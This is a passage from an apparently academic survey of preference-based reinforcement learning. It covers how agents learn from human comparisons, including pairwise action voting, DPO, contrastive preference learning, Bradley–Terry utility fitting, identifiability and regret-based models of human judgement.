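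This method needs no distance function or theory of how the teacher judges, but it needs many answers. Ten candidate policies form 45 pairs, so 20 comparisons per pair would take 900 answers. Racing can reduce that number, but Wirth and colleagues point out that the algorithm cannot reuse the answers for new pairs of policies. The old answers concern trajectories that the new policies did not produce. A fitted utility, by contrast, can score a new trajectory without more answers from the teacher.

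In return, the method can handle cycles. Its guarantees concern the *Smith set*, the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside the group. If three policies beat each other in a circle and all three beat the rest, the Smith set contains all three. The designer still has to choose one of them to run, and cannot use the win counts to justify choosing it over the policy that beats it.

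### Letting classifiers vote on actions

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in a paper also called *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, rank actions within a state instead of whole policies. They present this as a compromise between learning a number for every action, which is more than the agent needs, and learning only the best action, which gives it no information about the alternatives.

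Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It picks a sample of states. In each one, it tries every action and follows the current policy from there, several times over.
2. It compares the resulting trajectories for each pair of actions. If one action comes out significantly better, it records a preference such as "left over straight at the table".
3. For each pair of actions, it trains a classifier that takes a state and predicts which of the two is better. With $k$ actions there are $k(k-1)/2$ classifiers.
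4. In the new policy, each classifier votes for one action of its pair, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Suppose the robot at the table can go left, straight or right. If the classifiers predict that left beats both straight and right, and that straight beats right, then left gets 2 votes, straight gets 1 and right gets 0, so the robot goes left. A utility function could produce the same order, for instance with values of 2, 1 and 0.

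Now suppose that right beats left, and the other two predictions stay the same. No utility function can represent this cycle, because it would need $U(\text{left}) > U(\text{straight}) > U(\text{right}) > U(\text{left})$. The three classifiers can represent it, but each action gets one vote, so the result is a tie.

Fürnkranz and colleagues use weighted votes, which will usually break such ties. If a classifier gives left a score of 0.9 against straight, left gets 0.9 of a vote and straight gets 0.1. If straight also scores 0.6 against right, and right scores 0.6 against left, the totals are 1.3 for left, 1.0 for right and 0.7 for straight. The robot therefore goes left, even though its classifier favours right over left. If a chair blocks the way straight ahead, only the comparison between left and right remains, and the robot goes right. The votes fully explain this change, but a bystander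 would probably find it strange that the robot switched because it lost an option it was not going to take.

Another way to handle cycles is to choose at random. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention the *von Neumann winner*, which researchers use when they study choices between actions without rewards. This is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy, counting a draw as half a win. If every comparison in the cycle above is certain, the robot achieves this by choosing each direction a third of the time. Against a robot that always goes left, it wins when it goes right, loses when it goes straight and draws when it goes left.

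### Two case studies without human teachers

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the voting method on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. They compared it with an earlier algorithm that learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of actions grows. With nine actions, the earlier algorithm could use 27 per cent of the sampled states in the pole problem and 15 per cent in the car problem. The voting method needs only one pair of actions that differ significantly, so it could use 78 per cent of the states in the pole problem and 54 per cent in the car problem.

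The voting method reached a clearly higher success rate as the number of actions increased from 3 to 17. To find out whether the classifiers or the extra comparisons were responsible, the researchers also trained the pairwise classifiers on the earlier algorithm's data alone. That version's best success rate fell as actions were added, much like the earlier algorithm's, so the benefit came from comparisons between second-rate actions. The study is good evidence that rankings use information efficiently, but all these comparisons came from simulated returns rather than human judgement.

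The second case study is the cancer treatment problem, in which earlier researchers had given the patient's death a reward of −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards with a rule for comparing simulated six-month treatments. A treatment the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient dies in both, the treatments are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. For each pair of doses, the algorithm compared ten pairs of simulated treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often.

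The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 others. None of the four constant doses, nor any random mixture of them, beat the policy on both toxicity and tumour size. The policy also ranked best on the risk of death, by a statistically significant margin. The preference rule is easy to read and assigns no numerical value to a death, but the researchers wrote it by hand, just as others write rewards by hand. A doctor might have made different comparisons, for example by accepting a slightly larger tumour in exchange for much lower toxicity.

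### When the teacher cannot rank two options

The cancer rule leaves many pairs of treatments unranked, so policies cannot be compared by expected return, as they usually are. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead use *stochastic dominance*. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or a better one.

Their numerical example also applies to the robot in the room. Suppose the robot can cross in four ways. Quick and wide is the best, slow and close is the worst, and the teacher cannot rank quick and close against slow and wide.

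| Crossing | Policy P | Policy Q | At least this good, P | At least this good, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and wide | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quick and close | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Slow and wide | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Slow and close | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P dominates Q, although the teacher never had to trade speed against distance. If P instead always produced quick, close crossings and Q always produced slow, wide ones, neither would dominate, and the robot would have to choose between them on some basis other than the preferences.

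Practical systems often discard pairs of trajectories that the teacher cannot rank. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat such pairs as information about a conflict between objectives. Their teacher can say that the first trajectory is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. If one of two equal trajectories became a second faster, the teacher would prefer it, but if the two were incomparable because the teacher was torn between speed and safety, the teacher would probably still be unable to choose.

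Their model is not free of numbers. It gives each trajectory one utility per objective, and the designer has to know how many objectives there are. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences in utility between two trajectories and $d$ the number of objectives. Each answer then has a score:

$$h_\succ = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_\prec = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{std}(\delta) + \beta.$$

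The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The standard deviation makes incomparability likely when the objectives favour different options. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the teacher calls the arc and the dash incomparable with a probability of 64 per cent if the arc is 3 units better on safety and 3 units worse on speed. If the arc is 3 units better on both, the teacher prefers it with a probability of 84 per cent.

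Drago and colleagues prove that learning from such answers is inherently harder than learning from ordinary preferences. With two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a convex loss, which would have no false minimum for training to get stuck in. This is because "incomparable" fits equally well whether the arc is safer and the dash faster or the reverse, but the average of the two, in which the crossings are equally safe and equally fast, fits badly. The paper gives an efficient way around the problem for two objectives, but the problem is still open for three.

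Another of their theorems limits what anyone can learn about the teacher's reasons. Even if the set of comparisons is rich and the utilities are linear in known features, the answers fully determine only the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they leave open which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers. Under this model, an explanation such as "the robot slowed down for safety" would need evidence beyond the comparisons.

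The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences. In the three-way cycle from Colaço Carr and colleagues, no option is better than another on every feature, so Drago and colleagues would expect the teacher to call all three pairs incomparable.

### Direct preference optimisation

Researchers developed direct preference optimisation for language models. Here the state is a prompt $x$, and the action is a complete answer $y$. The usual procedure fits a reward $r(x,y)$ to people's comparisons of answers, then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

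$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The second term measures how far the new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by a ratio $w(y)$ that grows exponentially with the reward:

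$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all possible answers, so it is expensive even to estimate. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log w(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The next step uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$, written in terms of the policy alone:

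$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \operatorname{logistic}\big( \beta \log w(y_1) - \beta \log w(y_2) \big).$$

Training adjusts $\pi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For example, if $\beta = 0.5$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred poem and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in brackets is $0.5 \log 4$, or about 0.69. The predicted chance of the observed choice is then two thirds.

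The derivation removes the separate reward model but still assumes that people choose according to a hidden reward, with Bradley–Terry noise, and that the best policy maximises that reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from the reference policy. The reward is now implicit in the policy, as Rafailov and colleagues indicate in their subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. They prove that, under mild conditions, the log ratio can represent any reward the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the choices nor the best policy. The method can therefore express the same preferences as the two-stage procedure. It cannot express cyclic preferences, because the log ratio gives each answer a single number.

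### Contrastive preference learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extend the idea to behaviour with many steps, such as a robot's. They assume that teachers judge a segment by its regret. The negative of a single step's regret is called the *optimal advantage*, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. In their preference model, the chance of preferring a segment depends on $G$, the discounted sum of its advantages:

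$$G(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t), \qquad \Pr(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{G(\sigma^+)}}{e^{G(\sigma^+)} + e^{G(\sigma^-)}}.$$

They then use a form of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices varied. In this setting, the best policy and the advantage determine each other:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

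Replacing each advantage with $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ gives a preference model that contains only the policy. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, there is no discounting, and each segment has two steps. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and those in the rejected segment 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted chance of the observed preference is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. Training raises this chance by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. The general objective of Wirth and colleagues similarly raises the probability of a preferred trajectory.

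The method still assumes a hidden reward, because the advantage in the first equation is defined by the teacher's own reward function. The algorithm also has to be given the teacher's discount factor. Hejna and colleagues prove that, however little data it is trained on, the method learns a policy that is optimal for *some* reward function. They also show that direct preference optimisation is a special case, in which every segment has one step and both segments start in the same state.

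### How direct methods compare with fitting a utility first

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments and precise measurements of the robot's state, it outperformed earlier methods on five of the six. With images instead of these measurements, it did about as well on most tasks as a method that fits a reward first, trained 1.6 times faster, and used less than a quarter of the parameters. But the simulated preferences were based on regret, exactly as the method assumes. Results were mixed on four datasets with 100 or 500 human preferences. The method scored 109 against 89 for the reward-based method on one hopping task, but 48 against 72 on one walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed rule that did not match regret.

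More recent papers still cite the practical advantages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that method is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning and repeats that work's two objections to the usual procedure, that people may not judge by summed rewards and that the reinforcement learning stage is computationally difficult.

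*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Its agent is first trained on recorded behaviour without labels and learns where its actions tend to lead. This gives it a family of policies, each indexed by a list of numbers $z$. The method then uses the preferences to find the right $z$, moving it towards a summary of the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones, while fine-tuning what the agent learned earlier.

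Yang and colleagues also built a version that fits a Bradley–Terry reward and uses it in the fine-tuning. It did worse than their original method in all three groups of simulated walking and running tasks. Its average return was 537 against 622 for a cheetah-like robot, and 714 against 847 for a four-legged one. On two of the tasks, they found that the fitted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, so good and bad states received rewards that were too similar.

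Other results in the same paper suggest that leaving out the reward model is not better in general. On the four-legged robot, two older direct methods averaged 309 and 569, while OPRL, which fits a reward, averaged 631. On tasks in which a point has to reach a corner, the direct methods averaged 16 and 24, and OPRL averaged 338. OPRL had the advantage of choosing its own queries. Still, much of the new method's lead over the others probably comes from what it learns before it is trained on any preferences. With human labels on a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time and a reward-based method 70 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

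Even this method uses a reward in its derivation, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of learned features. Each $z$ corresponds to one set of weights.

### Explaining a policy that has no stated objective

A person can test a fitted utility even when it is hard to interpret, for instance by checking how the score changes as the robot gets closer to someone. A policy learned directly shows only which actions the robot chooses. An observer can see that the robot turns left at the table, but not how many seconds it would add to its trip to stay farther from someone.

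Direct preference optimisation seems to avoid this problem, because anyone with the model from both before and after training can calculate the implicit reward of any answer. These rewards can help reveal patterns, such as higher rewards for longer answers, but using them to explain a particular answer is close to circular. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the answer's probability. Saying that the model gave an answer because its implicit reward was high therefore means little more than that training made the answer likelier.

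A ranking of actions helps explain a single decision because it shows which alternatives were judged worse, and the comparisons behind it can be concrete. For example, a doctor can check and dispute the claim that a higher dose turned out better in nine of ten paired simulations. Such evidence exists only for states that the algorithm sampled. In other states, the classifiers are predicting which action is better. A ranking also does not show whether the best action is good. Fürnkranz and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where commentators may mark a move as excellent because it is the only one that avoids immediate defeat, although the resulting position is still poor.

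Learning directly from comparisons also leaves fewer steps that can go wrong between the comparisons and the behaviour. If a robot with a fitted utility misbehaves, either the utility is wrong or the training failed to maximise it, and an investigator has to find out which. With contrastive preference learning, there is only the policy to check. If the problem is small enough for the policy to have a separate entry for each state, the investigator can list every comparison that includes an action taken at the table in the room.

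That list will often be empty. Hejna and colleagues point out that there are usually far more combinations of state and action than there are comparisons, so many different policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. They add a loss term that favours actions found in the data. When no comparison covers the robot's situation, the teacher's preferences do not explain its choice, which comes from that term, its earlier training or the way its network generalises.

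## Fitting a numerical utility to comparisons

The teacher compares crossings without scoring them, but most methods fit a numerical utility function to the comparisons, partly because it can score new crossings without asking the teacher more questions. The fit depends on an assumption about how people choose, and even a good fit can leave much of the utility undetermined.

### A utility for two paths

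The simplest utility is a weighted sum. The designer describes each trajectory by a list of features $\psi(\tau)$, such as how long it takes, and the algorithm looks for a weight for each feature:

$$U(\tau) = \theta^\top \psi(\tau) = \sum_i \theta_i\, \psi_i(\tau).$$

Suppose the robot in the room can take two paths. Path A takes 10 seconds and spends 4 of them near the person. Path B takes 14 seconds and stays clear of the person throughout. If the weights are −0.5 for each second near the person and −0.2 for each second of travel, the utilities are

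$$U(A) = -0.5 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 10 = -4, \qquad U(B) = -0.5 \times 0 - 0.2 \times 14 = -2.8.$$

To learn the weights from answers, the algorithm also needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how utilities lead to answers. Most methods use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance of an answer depends on the difference between the two utilities:

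$$\Pr(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{U(B)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(B) - U(A))}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.77.$$

If two options have equal utility, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. As the gap widens, the chance that the one with higher utility is preferred approaches 1, so the model predicts that mistakes are most likely when the utilities are close. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

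### Hinge and logistic losses

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and adjusts it to fit the answers better. It could simply count the pairs that the weights put in the wrong order, but that count changes only when a pair flips, so it rarely shows which way to adjust. Most methods therefore use a loss that varies smoothly with $d$, the utility of the preferred option minus that of the rejected one. Two common choices are

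$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, 1 - d), \qquad L_{\text{logistic}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}.$$

The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, so minimising it makes the observed answers as probable as possible. The losses for the two paths are as follows.

| Weights (near person, travel) | Teacher prefers | $d$ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
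| −0.25, −0.1 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| −0.5, −0.2 | B | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 |
| −1, −0.4 | B | 2.4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| −0.5, −0.2 | A | −1.2 | 2.2 | 1.46 |

The hinge loss is zero once the preferred option's utility is higher by at least 1. The logistic loss keeps falling as that lead grows, so if some set of weights puts every pair in the right order, doubling those weights always improves the fit. Designers usually penalise large weights to stop them growing without limit. The size of the fitted weights then depends on the penalty as well as on the teacher's comparisons.

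Some of the algorithms that Wirth and colleagues survey keep a probability distribution over the weights instead of one best set. This takes more computation, but it would give a more accurate explanation, since it shows how uncertain the weights remain after the comparisons.

### What the answers reveal about the weights

The difference in utility between B and A is four times the gap between the two weights, so a preference for B shows only that a second near the person is worse than a second of travel. More answers can narrow this down. Suppose the teacher prefers a 19-second path that avoids the person to path A, but prefers A to a 21-second path that avoids the person. The teacher would then accept 9 extra seconds of travel, but not 11, to avoid 4 seconds near the person. If neither answer is a mistake, avoiding each second near the person is worth between 2.25 and 2.75 seconds of delay.

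With the weights above, the exact figure is 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 seconds. A bystander can easily understand and dispute a statement like "the robot will wait two and a half seconds to avoid one second near you". But the questions that determine the figure precisely are the hardest to answer consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the teacher gives the expected answer to each of the last two questions only 55 per cent of the time, so the algorithm would need many such answers.

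Doubling both weights leaves the ratio at 2.5 and the ranking of all paths unchanged, but it raises the predicted chance of choosing B from 0.77 to 0.92. An algorithm given many answers to the same choice could distinguish the original weights from the doubled ones, but it could not determine whether the teacher cared more or was just more consistent. Researchers often include a factor $\beta$ for consistency, so that the chance depends on $\beta\,(U(B) - U(A))$. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the weights, so a large fitted penalty isn't evidence that the teacher feels strongly about closeness unless something else fixes $\beta$.

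Comparisons can leave the weight on travel time undetermined. If the teacher compares two-second clips instead of whole crossings, both clips include the same −0.4 for travel, which cancels. Any travel weight then fits the answers equally well, even +0.2, which would reward the robot for wandering around the room and never docking. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if people judge equal-length segments by undiscounted return, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of their answers. The constant can still reverse the task when the agent's behaviour determines how soon an episode ends.

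### Utilities that no comparison can tell apart

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what a teacher's answers would determine if there were infinitely many of them. A reward is *identifiable* to the extent that such answers would settle it. One kind of change that often escapes detection is *potential shaping*, which attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds the change in that number to the reward:

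$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to the dock in metres, with no discounting. The robot gains 1 for every metre it moves towards the dock and loses 1 for every metre it moves away. If the door is 6 metres from the dock, every complete crossing gains 6, whatever the route. Comparisons of complete crossings therefore cannot show whether the teacher values progress at each step. The best policy is the same either way, but someone reading the two rewards step by step would describe two different objectives.

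Skalse and colleagues work out how much remains open for several kinds of comparison.

| What the teacher compares | What can change without affecting the answers |
|---|---|
| Segments of any length, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry mistakes | Rewards for transitions the agent can never reach, and potential shaping that treats all starting states alike |
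| Segments of any length, without mistakes | Rewards for impossible transitions, the scale and, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards |
| Whole trajectories, without mistakes | At least the scale, the same potential shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Gambles between whole trajectories, without mistakes | Exactly the scale, the same potential shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |

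The first row doesn't conflict with the problem of the travel weight, because Skalse and colleagues take $\beta$ as given and allow comparisons between segments of different lengths, even between a single step and no step. Such comparisons would reveal how much each second lowers the utility.

A teacher who makes mistakes reveals more than one who doesn't, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in value, whereas a perfect ranking shows only their order. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins $r$ or loses 10, with equal chances. A teacher who ranks the outcomes perfectly puts the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether $r$ is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth −0.5 on average when $r$ is 9 and +0.5 when $r$ is 11, so the best action differs.

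In principle, we could work out $r$ from how often a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the safe result to the win. With $\beta = 1$, this would happen about once in 8,000 answers if $r$ is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11, so no practical number of questions would distinguish these values. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend on unlimited data and on the exact form of the mistakes. Asking the teacher to compare gambles is more direct. A teacher who prefers the safe result to an even chance of the win and the loss has shown that the risky action isn't worth taking.

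This ambiguity is often harmless while the robot stays in the same environment, because neither scale nor potential shaping affects which policy is best. It matters more when the environment changes. If the floor was never slippery in training, no comparison showed the robot sliding into somebody, so the utility of a slide will be whatever the fitting method happened to assign.

### Working out which steps earned the preference

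The utility for the two paths already contains one solution to the credit assignment problem. It gives each second near the person −0.7 and every other second −0.2, which adds up to −4 for path A. But the seconds near the person all get the same value because of the features the designer chose. The teacher may have disliked only the closest moment and not minded the other three seconds near the person.

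Wirth and colleagues describe three kinds of utility, which handle the problem differently. A *value-based* utility, fitted to the long-term state preferences described earlier, scores a state by how well things are expected to go from there. The teacher has already judged what will follow from each state, so the algorithm doesn't need to assign credit. But the scores assume one particular way of acting from that state onward, which makes them hard to reuse in another room.

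A *return-based* utility scores a whole trajectory without dividing the score among its steps. Akrour and colleagues, for instance, grouped similar states into clusters and described a trajectory by the share of time it spent in each. The algorithm can search for policies whose trajectories score well. But if someone asks why the robot turned left at the table, the utility can only show that the robot's whole trajectory scored higher than another.

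The usual kind of utility is *reward-based*. It scores each state and action and adds up the scores. It transfers to new settings more easily because it doesn't depend on how the world responds to actions. But it requires the teacher's evaluation to be a sum of separate judgements, each depending only on the current state and action. This requirement isn't met if a second approach to the person is worse because of the first, or if the teacher can see a startled expression that the robot's sensors can't detect. The algorithm will still divide the preference among the steps, and will credit or blame some of them wrongly.

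An alternative is to divide the credit among the steps using a fixed rule. Wirth and Fürnkranz assumed that every step contributed equally to the result, which let their algorithm learn from fewer comparisons. But Wirth and colleagues note that many tasks don't satisfy this assumption.

### A deep network as the utility

Earlier utilities mostly used features that a designer had chosen. Christiano and colleagues instead used a deep neural network, which took as input the robot's observations and actions or, for Atari games, the last four frames on the screen. Acting, comparing and updating ran at the same time, and the algorithm refitted the network with the logistic loss.

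The clips lasted one or two seconds and generally started from different states. People could choose either clip, call them equal or say that they couldn't compare them. The algorithm discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks and held back part of the data to check for overfitting. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs. For the two paths, this lowers the predicted chance of choosing B from 0.77 to 0.74, and the chance can't exceed 0.95 however large the gap in utility. The assumption also limits the loss from a careless answer on an obvious pair. If the gap is 10, the logistic loss for the wrong answer is about 3 instead of 10.

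In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except in one task where they did better. Results in seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent failed to beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

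In the best-known result, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. There was no obvious way to write a reward for backflips. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but hired contractors made most of those for the standard tasks, usually in three to five seconds each. The researchers reported that people judged only about 0.1 per cent of the agent's interactions. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

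An agent can also learn about the goal from when episodes end, without any comparisons. In the standard versions of the robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings and put a penalty in the hidden reward instead, so the agent had to learn from the answers that falling was bad. Knox and colleagues suggest that the widespread use of fixed-length episodes may be partly due to the problem of the constant, because a bonus for every step does no harm when every episode has the same number of steps.

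When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The early clips had taught the network only part of the task. In the robotics tasks, agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents trained with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the network gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before something good. This helps training but makes the utility harder to interpret, because a high score for a step may mean that the step is good in itself or only that it tends to lead to something good.

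### Later systems and wrong answers

Much of the later work keeps this design and tries to get more from each answer. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes an agent that first imitates a human player and then improves using a reward fitted to comparisons. This let it learn games that need a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that lets teachers show how strongly they prefer a clip by giving any value between 0 and 1. Another method saves the teacher time by adding its own labels to pairs for which the fitted utility already gives a confident prediction, though these labels are the model's predictions rather than a person's preferences.

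The same survey describes a benchmark with simulated teachers that can be short-sighted, skip questions or make mistakes. The method of Christiano and colleagues and a more efficient successor both performed well when the teacher made no mistakes, but much worse when the answers became more random.

In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) report that the vast majority of methods still rely on the Bradley–Terry model. They object that the model rules out cyclic preferences, can overfit individual rankings and performs poorly when labels are wrong. They cite studies in which human labellers disagreed about 25 per cent of the time. If all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong about 15 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences in taste, which a correction for mistakes should not remove.

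Their alternative breaks up the pairs, putting all preferred clips in one set and all rejected clips in another. It trains a network to tell the sets apart and rewards the agent for behaviour that resembles the preferred set. Rajaram and colleagues changed up to 40 per cent of the labels in human datasets to wrong ones. Their method's results stayed stable with up to 20 per cent of labels wrong, while some competing methods lost as much as 73 per cent of their performance on particular datasets. The drawback is that a good crossing goes into the rejected set if it lost to an excellent one. The reward is also no easier to explain, because it doesn't show in what respect the behaviour resembles what people liked.

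### Whether people judge by return

The Bradley–Terry utilities above all assume that people judge by return. Knox and colleagues tested this against regret, the alternative introduced earlier. When every action has a certain result, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ can be written as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[ \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Big].$$

The sum in the middle is the return. Someone who judges by regret also considers how promising the situation was at the start and end of the clip.

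The researchers recruited people online and taught them the delivery game described earlier, on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game or were too inattentive, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

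The researchers first looked at pairs of routes with the same difference in return. If only return mattered, where the routes started and ended should not have affected people's answers, but it did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted held-back answers. The average logistic loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for return, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model did well, since the typical probability given to the actual answer was about 57 per cent under regret and 54 per cent under return. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because people could also say that they had no preference.

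The regret model also needed fewer answers. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the utility fitted under it produced near-optimal driving more often than the one fitted under the return model. With about 180 or more, both utilities always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the return model's results. Without that batch, the return model did worse than choosing moves at random.

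Knox and colleagues tested the regret model in a small game whose reward was a weighted sum of six known features. Fitting a utility under this model is harder in larger problems, because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible behaviour for every utility it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this behaviour using a set of policies they had prepared in advance.

The choice of model also affects what the fitted numbers mean. Take the robot that loses 1 point per second, and suppose the teacher judges its clips by regret while the algorithm assumes return. A second spent walking towards the dock has no regret, and a second spent walking away has a regret of 2, so the algorithm will fit "rewards" of 0 and −2, up to a constant. Someone reading these numbers would conclude that the teacher doesn't mind delay but dislikes the robot walking away from the dock, when delay is the only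 thing the teacher minds. The title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* refers to this error.

In theory, regret has another advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret always identify the best policies, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. In the gamble example, a teacher who judges by regret prefers the risky action when $r$ is 11, whether it wins or loses, and prefers the safe action when $r$ is 9. But this teacher has to approve of a sensible gamble even after watching it fail. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

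Regret also determines the reward less fully. It depends only on the long-term values of actions, and Skalse and colleagues prove that such data can't guarantee a reward that works in an environment with different dynamics. The proof applies to rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. Answers based on regret are therefore good evidence about what the robot should do in this room but weaker evidence about what it should do in another.

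### Leading people to judge as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's answers rather than the model, using the displayed numbers, training and reworded questions described earlier. The table gives the share of answers each model predicts correctly if the return model always picks the route with the higher return and the regret model always picks the one with the lower regret.

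| Method of influence | Model | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | Return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, different game | Return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
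| Wording of the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four experiments, regret predicted the uninfluenced group's answers better than return did, which supports the earlier study. The earlier finding that people trained to use return followed it less closely than untrained people followed regret depends on the measure used. In the row for training in a different game, it holds by logistic loss but not by the share of correct predictions, which was 86.3 per cent for the people trained to use return and 72.9 per cent for the untrained people.

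Rewording can also have unintended effects. In another experiment, the vehicle could enter tunnels that led to a random exit. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the reward along the route and the prospects at its end. Instead, it shifted their answers significantly towards the regret model, which a different question was meant to encourage.

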